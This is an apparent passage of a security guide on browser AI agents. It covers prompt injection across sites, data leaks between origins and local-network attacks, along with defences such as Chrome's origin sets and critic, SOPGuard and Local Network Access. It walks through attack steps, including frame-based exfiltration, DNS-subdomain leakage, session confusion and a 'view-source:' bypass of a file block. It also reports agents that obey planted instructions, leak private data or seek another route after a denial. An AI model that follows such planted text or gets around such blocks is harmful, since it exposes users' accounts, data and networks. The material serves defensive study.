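People who see many harmless requests may start approving them automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. According to a second-hand report from the software vendor Hyrax, people in Anthropic's tests blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using these results to promote automatic review, and browser users may behave differently from programmers.

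Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31.

But reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests. An unwanted purchase can also look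 helpful to someone who isn't tired.

Software should therefore block clear violations, such as a password going to the wrong domain, without offering an "allow" button. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents often look for another route after a denial, so a refusal should cover the result as well as the individual click. Prompts should be kept for rare decisions that the user can judge. For the Tarn Paper invoice, one prompt before the sign-in and another before the payment should be enough.

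## Stopping one website from using the agent against another account

An agent can do harm even when every site in a task is genuine. Suppose the office mailbox, the accounting software and Tarn Paper's payment page all pass the domain check, and the agent enters each password only where it belongs. A stranger can still use an email to tell the agent to copy figures from the accounting software into a public form. The domain check controls where a password may go, but it doesn't control the other information the agent carries between sites or stop an instruction on one site from causing an action on another.

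### How data and orders cross between sites

Trail of Bits divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and whatever the agent has read so far. Third-party servers usually run the AI model. Each website the user visits is its own zone, which the firm calls a browsing origin. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

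Most of the agent's tools move data between zones, and Trail of Bits names four kinds of transfer that can go wrong. "Injection" brings a stranger's text into the chat context, and "context in" adds private data from a website to it. "Context out" sends data from the chat to an outside server. "Reverse context in" uses the chat to change something in the browser, such as which account is signed in.

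Injection, where an attacker's text enters the agent's context, can by itself make the agent give a wrong answer. If the agent can also send data from its context to other sites, the attack can leak the conversation. If it can bring in data from signed-in sites as well, an attacker can have it fetch a private page and send the contents away. Trail of Bits did this with several products. In one case, a direct message on Instagram made the agent collect the user's contact names or message snippets when the user asked for a summary. The hostile text and the private data were on the same site, so isolating sites from each other wouldn't have prevented the agent from reading them together.

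A limit on which sites the agent can contact may also leak data. Trail of Bits got past such a limit by putting data in the name of a non-existent subdomain of a permitted site. The lookup for that name revealed the data to anyone who could watch the unencrypted traffic.

The firm's "session confusion" attack does the opposite and signs the user in to the attacker's account. Some services email their customers a link that signs in whoever opens it. The researchers put such a link, for an account they controlled, on a page with a prompt injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. The user might then upload a document or enter personal details, thinking the account was their own, and the attacker could read them. Checking the domain wouldn't reveal the switch, because the service is genuine, but checking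 the account name before entering anything would.

Trail of Bits didn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so its results can't be used to choose between today's agents.

### The University of Washington attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who work at the University of Washington, studied named products. Their main attack has six steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page.
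2. That page loads a sensitive page from another origin, such as the user's bank, in a frame.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads both pages and obeys an instruction in the attacker's text to include the framed content.
5. The agent enters the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself and sends the data to the attacker.

The agent breaks the same-origin policy's separation at step 4 because it processes the two pages as one. The protection then depends only on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

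This version of the attack also requires the bank to let other sites frame its page, and the bank's cookie settings to let the framed page load as signed in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that, because of these restrictions, framed pages on the modern web generally don't contain secrets. The reverse version is more worrying. A malicious advertisement in a frame on the user's webmail page could get the agent to read the mail around it, and the mail service's framing rules wouldn't prevent this because the sensitive page is the outer one.

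The researchers tested seven products by hand on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions. They built test pages on two domains and asked each agent the same kinds of question. The table shows the abilities most relevant to a cross-site attack.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages at the user's request | Reads masked passwords |
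|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, when logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

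The first four agents could both read across origins and type, as the attack requires. Claude in Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, including inside a frame from another origin. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent only the text of the outer page, in a prompt the user could see.

The complete attack worked only on Atlas, in both directions. Atlas was also the only agent that followed a test page's instructions when the user typed "please do what the page instructs". Gemini, Claude and Comet refused, and the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. They note that their attempts were deliberately simple, so the refusals are weak evidence that these agents would resist a determined attacker.

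Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox hadn't replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since a user who tells the agent to obey a page has done part of the attacker's work. But OpenAI is treating the model's resistance to prompt injection as the security boundary, which the study criticises.

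Later demonstrations showed working injections against some of the other products. LayerX's GitHub puzzle, published in June 2026 as BioShocking, led agents from a hostile page to a repository on a genuine site where the user was signed in. Zenity's August attacks also crossed accounts, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* says approval prompts didn't reliably stop every sequence. The article, by a security vendor relaying press coverage, also says the research didn't confirm widespread exploitation.

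### Measuring leaks from one site to another

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often an agent carries private data to the wrong site, which these demonstrations don't show. The agent first does a job involving private information on one of ten kinds of site, such as a bank, a pharmacy or a mailbox. The user then gives it a harmless job on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write the private information into the page. Most of the pages are synthetic copies. A trial counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

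In the published counts, Atlas running GPT-5.5 leaked in 99 of 150 trials (66%). Comet leaked in 92 of 150 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had to operate both products by hand, so they ran each pair of sites only three times, and the result for any one pair is unreliable. The pattern across destination sites is clearer, with Atlas leaking in 29 of 30 trials on Google Forms but 12 of 30 on GitHub. An attacker controls an entire Google Form and can make the request look like one of its questions, but on GitHub can only post beside other people's text.

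An agent keeps a history of what it has read, and in these trials it copied the private data from that history, so the data didn't have to be on screen at the time. Closing the bank's tab before opening a form doesn't help if you continue the same conversation.

Agents can also leak private data without an attacker. In a smaller test with the open-source browser BrowserOS, the user asked the agent to summarise a page that contained a frame from another origin and write the summary in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame into the box every time, with all three models. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the two pages were separate and neither contained an injection. The 100% failure rate therefore comes from the frame and the user's broad request, and doesn't measure the risk of ordinary browsing between tabs.

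### Origin sets and the critic in Chrome

According to Parker, Google's design for Chrome assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool the planner, the model that chooses Gemini's next action. Google therefore puts other components between the planner and the browser, and keeps web content away from the components that make security decisions.

The first of these is a pair of lists that Chrome keeps for each session, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. When the planner proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to the user's task and, in the full design, which list it belongs on. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't send the frame's content to the model.

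The lists limit leaks because an agent can't leak data it never received, and it can send the data it did receive only to the writable origins. A hostile page can't influence the gating function, because the function never receives untrusted web content.

The second component, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate Gemini model that reviews each proposed action. It receives information about the action, but not the unfiltered page that may have prompted it. If the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal, the critic rejects it and sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic examines moves to origins that aren't yet on the readable list, including those the page starts.

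Keeping the page from the critic leaves it with less evidence for judging an action. A click on "Confirm", for example, may be harmless on one page and change the delivery address on another. Parker accepts this, but argues that the critic's job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject.

Chrome also limits the web addresses that the model can generate to known, public ones. A hijacked agent can send data away without using a form, by putting the data in an address and opening it, as Comet did with the 1Password login. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

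Google first released a simpler version of the design that Parker describes in his December 2025 post. He says it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how users' tasks interacted with the restrictions. That version therefore did not distinguish between sites the agent only needs to read and sites where it needs to act. Google's 2026 guide for business customers says that Chrome restricts the agent to relevant sites, which could describe either version.

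In the Washington tests in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins, which the full design would allow only if those origins were on the list. The gating function may have classified the frames as relevant because the user had asked about the whole page, or the browser may not have been filtering frames yet.

Months after Parker's post, Zenity got Gemini to delete rented servers, which also shows that a harmful action can get past the combined layers. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break these boundaries.

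Chrome also scans each page for prompt injection while the planner works, although Parker says the scanner can't catch everything. Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on SOPBench's pages. One of them, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site. Another, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe misses too many hostile pages to be the main defence, and WebSentinel's false alarms would interrupt people constantly.

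### Labelling data with SOPGuard

Chrome's lists control which sites the agent can use. SOPGuard, Wang and colleagues' addition to BrowserOS, instead tracks where each piece of information came from.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. Anything the agent derives from that text inherits the label. If the agent reads last month's invoices in the accounting software and calculates their average, the average carries the accounting software's label, even though the number appears nowhere on the site. A result that draws on several sites carries all their labels.

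When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard checks the text's labels. The agent can proceed without asking only if the text has no labels from any origin other than the page's own. Otherwise, SOPGuard stops the action and shows the user both origins, with buttons to approve or deny it. Origins must match exactly, so typing text from http://www.example.com into a page at https://www.example.com also triggers a prompt.

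In SOPBench, this reduced the violation rate to zero, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and success on four sets of harmless tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount over five runs.

Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so their result of zero violations means only that no data crossed without a prompt. It doesn't show that people would refuse the prompts they should, and the studies of confirmations in the previous section suggest that many wouldn't.

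The labels also depend on a model, because SOPGuard relies on the agent to identify which earlier texts contributed to a sentence. Attaching every origin the agent has visited would be simpler, but it would produce a warning for almost every action late in a long session. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 reached an average overlap of at least 0.955 with the labels that human reviewers assigned, where 1 means identical sets. That's accurate, but it isn't a guarantee like the one the same-origin policy gives. If the agent leaves out the bank's label, SOPGuard can't compare that label with the destination.

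SOPGuard also tracks only data that moves between origins. Its label check would not stop an injected instruction to press "Delete account" on another site, because pressing the button moves no text between origins. Chrome's gating function and critic are better suited to that attack.

### A recipe, a grocery cart and an open mailbox

Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks the agent to add the ingredients of a lasagne recipe at recipes.example to the cart at grocer.example, while webmail is open in a third tab. An attacker has posted a comment under the recipe instructing the agent to copy the newest email into the recipe site's comment box.

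Without origin sets, a fooled agent can switch to the webmail tab, where the user is signed in, read the message, return to the recipe and post the text publicly. Each step is an action that the agent might take in a legitimate task.

With the two lists, recipes.example is readable and grocer.example is writable. The comment still reaches the planner, because the agent has to read the recipe page. But when the planner requests access to the webmail site, the gating function should refuse, because email has nothing to do with the shopping. If it mistakenly let the agent read the mail, the agent still couldn't type the text into the recipe site, which is read-only, or put it in an invented web address.

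The first release had only one list, so if the recipe site had to be on it for the agent to read the page, the agent could also type in the comment box. Mistakenly giving the agent access to the webmail would then be enough to cause a leak. The user can reduce this risk by closing the webmail tab and, above all, by not sharing it with the agent, because the planner may use any page the user explicitly shares in the session.

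Trail of Bits proposes a much stricter rule. The agent can contact any site while its conversation contains no web content. Once it has read content from one origin, it can contact only that origin. After it has read content from two or more, it can contact none. The table compares this rule with Chrome's full design and SOPGuard.

| What the agent tries to do | Trail of Bits' rule | Chrome's two lists | SOPGuard |
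|---|---|---|---|
| Open the grocer's site after reading the recipe | Blocks it | Allow it if the gating function finds it relevant | Allows it |
| Type an ingredient from the recipe into the grocer's search box | Never gets that far | Allow it | Asks the user |
| Open the webmail | Blocks it | Should block it as irrelevant | Allows it |
| Type an email into the recipe's comment box | Never gets that far | Block it, because the site is read-only | Asks the user |

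Trail of Bits' rule is the easiest to verify, but it prevents the task the user asked for. It suits an agent that summarises pages or works within one account. SOPGuard allows the shopping, but it shows the same kind of prompt for transferring the ingredients as for leaking the email. A user who has just approved "tomatoes" and "ricotta" may well approve the next prompt without reading it. Chrome's design handles the task most smoothly, provided the gating function makes good decisions.

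None of the three helps much against an attack that stays inside the permitted sites. The hostile comment could list six jars of saffron among the lasagne ingredients. The agent would then add them to the cart, and the critic might well accept this as part of the task. An instruction in a product review on grocer.example could make the agent post the customer's home address in a reply, because the agent is allowed to both read and write on that site. SOPGuard wouldn't block this either, because the address has the grocer's own label.

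A single origin can contain text from unrelated people. *SPIDES* (2026), a design that tracks the flow of information through browser agents, points out that a web page mixes content from its operator, its users and third parties such as advertisers, and treats labelling that content as a separate research problem. A defence that labels everything on a shop's page as coming from the shop will give a stranger's review the same level of trust as the shop's own price.

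The risk rises when the task requires access to a sensitive site. If the user asks the agent to order whatever her sister listed in an email, the agent must be able to read the mailbox, and a hostile message there can reach the planner. Read-only access would still keep the agent from forwarding the mail. If she also asks the agent to reply to her sister, it needs write access, which lets it send anything to anyone. She is safer copying the list into the agent's instructions and writing the reply herself. For the invoice task, the separate forwarding mailbox is safer for the same reason, since the agent only needs to read it.

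### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Developers often summarise their defences with an attack success rate. Anthropic reported a rate of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use in November 2025, and it reports less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8. SOPBench found that Comet leaked information in 61% of trials with another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6. These figures can all be correct because the tests differed in their models, browsers, and attackers' methods and goals.

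SOPBench shows how much an agent's leak rate can depend on the attacker alone. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 against instructions planted on Reddit. Handwritten instructions produced an average leak rate of about 20% across the ten kinds of private site. The average rose to about 54% after another AI model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, using feedback on why each attempt had succeeded or failed. A developer who tested the same product with only the handwritten instructions could have published a rate less than half as high.

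*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives the general reason: a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker can do. Guardio's repeatedly rewritten scam page was an example.

The number of attempts matters too. A success rate of 1% might mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, or that an attacker who gets a hundred attempts at each scenario succeeds in one scenario in a hundred. If 1% is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts 63% of the time. At 0.08% per attempt, that would fall to about 8%. If 1% is the rate per scenario, it already accounts for all hundred attempts. A published rate should therefore come with the number of attempts and a description of what counts as one.

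The software around the model can also change the result. With the same GPT-5.4-mini model and hand-written attacks, an older agent called SeeAct leaked in more than 80% of trials for 32 of the 50 pairs of sites, while BrowserOS did so for 21. *Harness Matters* (2026) criticizes the research as a whole because its findings are often tied to specific agents. A model's low leak rate in one agent is little evidence that it will be safe in a browser that gives it more powers or fewer checks.

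Attack success rates in academic papers can also exaggerate the danger of current products. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found that the rates of 42% to 98% in recent papers come mostly from retired models and from whichever model did worst in each paper.

Some developers haven't published an attack success rate for their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the documentation for deployed agents, found no agent-specific safety evaluations or third-party tests disclosed for Comet, although Perplexity had published research on prompt injection. Parker says that Google uses attack success rates to check every change to Chrome's agent, but his post doesn't give any of the rates.

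Comparisons within a single test, such as SOPBench's results for BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard, are more useful because the attacker, the tasks and the definition of success stay the same. Someone choosing an agent for signed-in accounts should look for such a comparison, then consider what a successful attack could reach. Even a 0.08% success rate means one success in 1,250 attempts, and the damage depends on whether the agent had access to a shopping cart or the whole mailbox.

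## Why agents are kept away from the local network

An agent on an office computer can still reach the office network even when it uses an empty browser profile. The router's settings, the printer's control page and web pages served by programs on the computer often require no account.

### Which addresses are local

Browser makers sort IP addresses into three groups, according to MDN's *Local network access*. A public address leads to the same machine from anywhere in the world. A local address, such as 192.168.0.1, has meaning only within one network. A loopback address, such as 127.0.0.1, leads back to the device that uses it. Both local and loopback addresses count as local targets here.

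The ranges below come from IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space*, the official register, and WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard for browsers.

| Kind | Addresses or names | What typically answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 | Programs on the same computer, such as developers' test servers, databases and the control ports of AI agents |
| Private IPv4 | 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255; 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255; 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | Routers, printers, cameras, file servers and internal office tools |
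| Link-local | 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 | Devices on the same cable or Wi-Fi network; on rented cloud servers, the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 |
| Carrier-grade shared space | 100.64.0.0 to 100.127.255.255 | An internet provider's equipment; computers on some VPNs |
| IPv6 loopback | ::1 | The same programs as 127.0.0.1 |
| IPv6 unique local | fc00::/7, which means addresses beginning with fc or fd | The same devices as private IPv4 |
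| IPv6 link-local | fe80::/10, which means addresses beginning with fe8 to feb | Devices on the same cable or Wi-Fi network |
| The name localhost | Stands for a loopback address | Programs on the same computer |
| Names ending in .local | The computer asks the local network which device has the name | Printers, speakers and other home or office devices |

The metadata service needs particular care because it often exposes temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. A server rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can get these, along with other details about itself, from the address 169.254.169.254. Google and Microsoft require a special header on each request, and the newer version of Amazon's service requires a token, so simply opening the address reveals nothing. Amazon's older version, however, responds to a plain request.

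The table doesn't cover every local target. Some offices give their printers public IPv6 addresses and rely on a firewall to block outsiders. The WICG draft would treat those printers as public unless an administrator overrides the setting. An ordinary domain name can also lead to a local target, because its owner chooses the address behind it. In *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) examined 45,000 popular domains and found that 58 led straight to 127.0.0.1.

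### Why local devices ask for so little

The makers of local devices often assume that anyone who can connect to a device is allowed to use it. A router normally keeps strangers on the internet from starting a connection to the office printer, so a password on the printer seems like a nuisance. Many devices have no password, or have the same default password on every unit. Software developers make the same assumption about loopback addresses, which only programs on the computer itself can use.

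A browser undermines this because it sits inside the network but runs code and opens links from outside. In a June 2025 request for a review of the new browser standard, Chrome engineer Hubert Chao called the browser a "confused deputy" inside the user's network. His example was a malicious website that attacks the visitor's printer through the browser. Such attacks long predate AI agents. According to Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access update* (2021), attacks on routers and other private devices had affected hundreds of thousands of users and let attackers redirect them to malicious servers.

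A stranger can steer an agent's browser with ordinary sentences. Suppose someone asks an agent how quickly Tarn Paper delivers, and a stranger's review on the supplier's site tells AI assistants to look up the office router's model and mention it in a reply. If the agent follows these instructions, the result is harmless, but each step breaks an assumption.

| What happens | Assumption that fails |
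|---|---|
| The agent reads the review and follows its instruction | Text on a page can inform visitors but can't direct their browsers |
| The browser opens 192.168.1.1 | A request from inside the office reflects what somebody in the office wants |
| The router shows its status page without a password | Anyone who can open the page is allowed to read it |
| The agent reads the model's name | One website can't learn what another one displays |
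| The agent posts the name under the review | Information leaves the office only when somebody decides to send it |

A router with a password would stop this at the third step, unless the browser has saved the password or the agent tries the default one from the manual. An agent that gets in could also change the router's settings. The most valuable setting to an attacker is probably the DNS server, which turns domain names into numerical addresses. An attacker who controls that server can send every computer in the office to the wrong site, even when people type the right address. On an https site, the browser would still show a certificate warning for the fake site.

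### Cross-site requests, server-side requests and agents

In **cross-site request forgery**, a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site or device, such as a router, and the visitor may not notice. The same-origin policy usually stops the page from reading the reply, so the attacker has to know in advance which request changes a setting on that model of router. The attack fails if the router requires a password that the browser doesn't supply.

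**Server-side request forgery** exploits a server's network access instead of a visitor's. Many websites fetch addresses that users submit, such as to show a preview of a link. If an attacker submits a link to 169.254.169.254, a server that doesn't check the address may fetch its own cloud credentials and display them in the preview. Here the attacker often sees the reply, but can usually make only the kind of request that the preview feature makes.

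An agent that navigates to a local address has fewer limits than a forged request. It reads the reply, so it can find the right menu on a router it has never encountered. It can fill in a login form, change a setting, check that the change worked, and send what it found to a public website. The attacker only needs to describe the goal. However, the attack is less predictable than a forged request because the model may refuse or misunderstand.

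Browser rules against cross-site requests don't necessarily cover the agent either. Titouan Rigoudy wrote that an earlier version of the browser standard aimed to prevent request forgery and would restrict only requests started by more public websites. It was not meant to stop a user from opening a printer's own page. MDN's list of requests restricted by the current version includes loading a local page in a frame but not opening one in the main window. An agent that enters 192.168.1.1 in the address bar looks like a user doing the same thing.

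### Whose network the agent can reach

A local browser exposes the networks the user's computer is on to the agent. For a laptop at home, that means the family's router and cameras. If the laptop is also connected to an employer's VPN, the agent may be able to open the company's internal sites.

A remote browser can't reach the office printer, but it may be able to reach the provider's network. In that browser, 127.0.0.1 refers to a machine run by the provider, and 169.254.169.254 may return credentials for the provider's cloud account. The provider has to keep each customer's agent away from the provider's internal systems and other customers' browsers, and customers can't easily check whether it does. Developers who run an agent's browser on a rented server have to restrict its access themselves, because the credentials at risk are their own.

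The local machines an agent can reach can change during a task. If Gemini Spark moves from the user's Chrome to a remote browser, the same local address will lead to a different machine or to nothing. A rule written only for the office network would then not cover the network the remote browser is on.

### AutoJack and AutoGen Studio

Three cases made public in 2026 show what can go wrong. The one closest to a browser agent is AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) found in its own AutoGen Studio and published in June. AutoGen Studio is an interface for prototyping with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for systems of several AI agents. It runs on the developer's computer, where it opened a connection point for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to tools.

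The attack begins when a browsing agent opens a hostile page on a computer that is also running AutoGen Studio. A script on the page connects to AutoGen Studio at localhost and sends it a command, which AutoGen Studio runs with the developer's permissions. In Microsoft's demonstration, asking an agent to summarise a web page caused the Windows calculator to open, but a real attacker could have run a much more harmful program.

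Three weaknesses made this possible:

- AutoGen Studio accepted connections that appeared to come from localhost.
- Its login check skipped MCP connections, because the developers had expected the MCP code to do its own check, and it didn't.
- The program ran whatever command the connection supplied, without a list of permitted programs.

Turning on a login for the rest of AutoGen Studio did not stop the attack. A model that resists prompt injection would not have helped once the page was open either, because the script made the connection without involving the model. Microsoft says its prompt-injection detector can catch the instruction that sends an agent to the page but can't stop the script that runs afterwards.

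Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. Microsoft says that the agent's browser passed a check that allowed only localhost because it was on the same machine. But a browser normally labels a script's connection with the site the script came from, wherever the browser is running, so a page from attacker.example should have failed the check. Microsoft doesn't explain why the label matched. An agent that runs its own code could have set the label to anything, so the check was weak in any case.

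Sources also disagree about which versions are affected. Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases from there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the code in both. The stable release, 0.4.2.2, doesn't contain it, and Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so probably few people were exposed. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

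The fix is in the project's main branch on GitHub from commit b047730 onwards. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on its own side under a one-time identifier and applies the normal login check to MCP connections. According to The Hacker News, as of June 2026 PyPI had no corrected build for people with the pre-releases, so they had to install from GitHub. Microsoft also advises developers to run browsing agents under a different user account, or in a separate container or virtual machine.

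### ClawJacked and OpenClaw

ClawJacked targeted the agent itself, whereas in AutoJack the agent carried the attack to another program. OpenClaw, the framework from Okta's pie-shop test, runs a control program called the gateway on the user's computer. The gateway listens on a loopback address and can pass commands to every device the user has connected. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how any website the user visited in an ordinary browser could take over the gateway.

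The page's script opened a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to the gateway. Browsers have traditionally let pages open WebSockets to other origins and read the replies. The script then guessed the password. OpenClaw limited wrong guesses from elsewhere but exempted connections from the same computer, and it didn't log failures. Oasis Security managed hundreds of guesses a second, enough to try a list of common passwords in under a second. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the script as a trusted device without asking the user.

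The attacker could then give the agent orders, read its logs and run commands on connected devices. The users had followed the normal setup and had a password, but it failed because the developers had relaxed their other safeguards for local connections. OpenClaw also lets users log in with a long random token, which nobody could guess at that speed.

OpenClaw's volunteers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, says the fix is in version 2026.2.25, while Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives 2026.2.26. Users with the later version are safe from this flaw, whichever is right.

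### PerplexedBrowser and local files

A browser can also open files on the computer's own disk, at addresses that begin with file://. This doesn't involve the network, but the risk is similar because anyone operating the browser can open those files.

Zenity Labs also used a calendar invitation like the one in its 1Password attack to target files on the user's computer. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it went to the researchers' website, which presented the remaining steps as a treasure hunt. Comet browsed the computer's folders, opened a file of dummy credentials, and sent out the contents in a web address. It warned the user after sending the data in one run, but gave no warning in another where it worked in the background.

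Zenity Labs refined the invitation on its own test accounts until it worked reliably, much as Guardio had refined its scam page. Zenity Labs does not report a success rate.

Perplexity needed two attempts to fix the flaw. Zenity Labs reported it on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026 that blocked the agent from file:// addresses. Four days later, the researchers got around it by putting "view-source:" in front of the address, a prefix that makes a browser show a page's code. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Neither company's account gives a version number, so Comet users should check that their copy was released after 13 February.

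Ordinary code enforces the final fix, so users can still open their own files in Comet but the agent can't.

### Tracking through the user's own device

A website can fingerprint people by checking which devices respond on their local network, without breaking into any of them. *Ready for Developer Testing* (Thompson, 2025) says Google is restricting local requests in Chrome to prevent this fingerprinting and request forgery. An agent that opens a router's status page could reveal far more, such as the Wi-Fi network's name and a list of connected phones.

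In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had used loopback addresses to track people on Android phones. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Millions of websites contain a Meta script that measures advertising. When somebody opened one of these sites, the script sent a tracking cookie to 127.0.0.1, where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta, which could then connect the visit to the person's account. Yandex's apps instead returned the phone's identifiers to Yandex's script on the page.

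Yandex did this from February 2017 and Meta from September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day of the disclosure. Yandex's apps waited about three days before listening, so a typical app test, which lasts minutes or hours, would have missed it. In April 2025, Vlummens and colleagues visited 100,000 popular sites from the United States with a browser that posed as an Android phone. On 17,368 of them, a script used WebRTC, a technology for video calls, to contact the phone itself. Meta was responsible for 99.2% of these cases.

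Clearing cookies or using Incognito mode didn't prevent the tracking, because the app recognised the person each time. A separate browser profile for an agent wouldn't prevent it either. However, the method needs a cooperating app on the same device, and the researchers saw Meta and Yandex use it only on Android. Their findings show what an open loopback address permits, but not that anyone has tracked browser agents this way.

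### What people lose when local addresses are blocked

Developers lose the most from this restriction. They test a website on their own computer before publishing it, typically at an address such as localhost:3000, and agents are well suited to clicking through a half-finished site. Office workers may want an agent to file expenses on an internal site, and someone at home might ask one to find out why the printer is offline.

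Some public websites also depend on local connections. Okta's sign-in pages can contact a program on the employee's computer to confirm who is signing in. Van Ieperen gives two more examples: eduVPN passes a successful web login to an app on the same device, and Plex's public website connects to a media server in the user's home. Blocking all local connections could break these services even if the agent never tries to open a local page.

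Most websites would lose little if agents couldn't reach the local network. Van Ieperen visited the 45,000 sites with Chrome and found that the local requests came mainly from bot detection, mistakes by developers, and attempts to reach a program on the visitor's computer. All 54 requests to addresses beginning with 10 came from one Colombian government website, which tried to load images from an internal server that the public can't reach.

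Automation software commonly controls Chrome through port 9222, so some bot-detection scripts try that port on the visitor's computer. A response suggests that a program is operating the browser, and the site may then block it. The port is also a valuable local target, because a program that can send it commands can use every account signed in to that browser.

Blocking local targets by default is right for most people, who can print a document or restart a router themselves. A developer's agent needs an exception, but only for the site under test, and it's safest if the agent doesn't open public pages during the same task. Developers are also the most likely to run AutoGen Studio, OpenClaw or an unprotected database on the same computer, so an exception for all of localhost would expose the users who could be harmed most.

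## Blocking local addresses in a way that holds

Browsers have recently begun to ask the user's permission before a website can contact a local address. This rule, called Local Network Access, helps against hostile pages, but in Chrome and Edge it doesn't apply when the agent itself opens a local address. An agent that runs near a router, a printer or a developer's test server therefore also needs a filter.

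### What Local Network Access does

The rule uses the three groups of addresses from the previous section: public, local and loopback. When a page from a public address tries to contact a local or loopback one, the browser holds the request and asks the user whether to allow it. If the user refuses, the request fails. The page must have a secure connection for the browser to ask, and Chrome rejects requests from other pages without a prompt. WICG's draft also covers an office intranet page that contacts a loopback address, but it notes that Chromium, the base of Chrome and Edge, currently enforces the rule only for public pages.

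The permission prompt relies on the user knowing what she is trying to do. In one of the draft's examples, a woman with a faulty printer visits the manufacturer's support site, which asks to connect to devices on her network. She approves because she came for help with the printer. When an unfamiliar site asks for the same permission while she is shopping for a part, she refuses.

An earlier design, Private Network Access, required permission from the device instead. A printer, for example, had to indicate in its reply that it accepted requests from public sites. This requirement caused compatibility problems. Van Ieperen points out that the design also wouldn't have prevented Meta's tracking on Android, because Meta's own app received the requests and could have granted permission.

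Chrome has enforced the new rule since version 142. *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2025) had announced it for version 141, but a bug threatened to break the sign-in pages of some public Wi-Fi networks on Android. The first release covered requests from a page's scripts, pages it opens in frames, and files it loads, such as images. It didn't cover WebSockets, which the ClawJacked attack used. Google postponed WebSocket coverage from version 144 to 147 (Chromestatus, *Intent to Extend Experiment*).

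Chrome originally had one permission for all local connections. As Chao announced in *Intent to Ship* (2026), version 145 split it into "local-network", for devices such as printers, and "loopback-network", for programs on the same computer. A support site allowed to connect to a printer no longer also gets access to a database on a developer's own computer.

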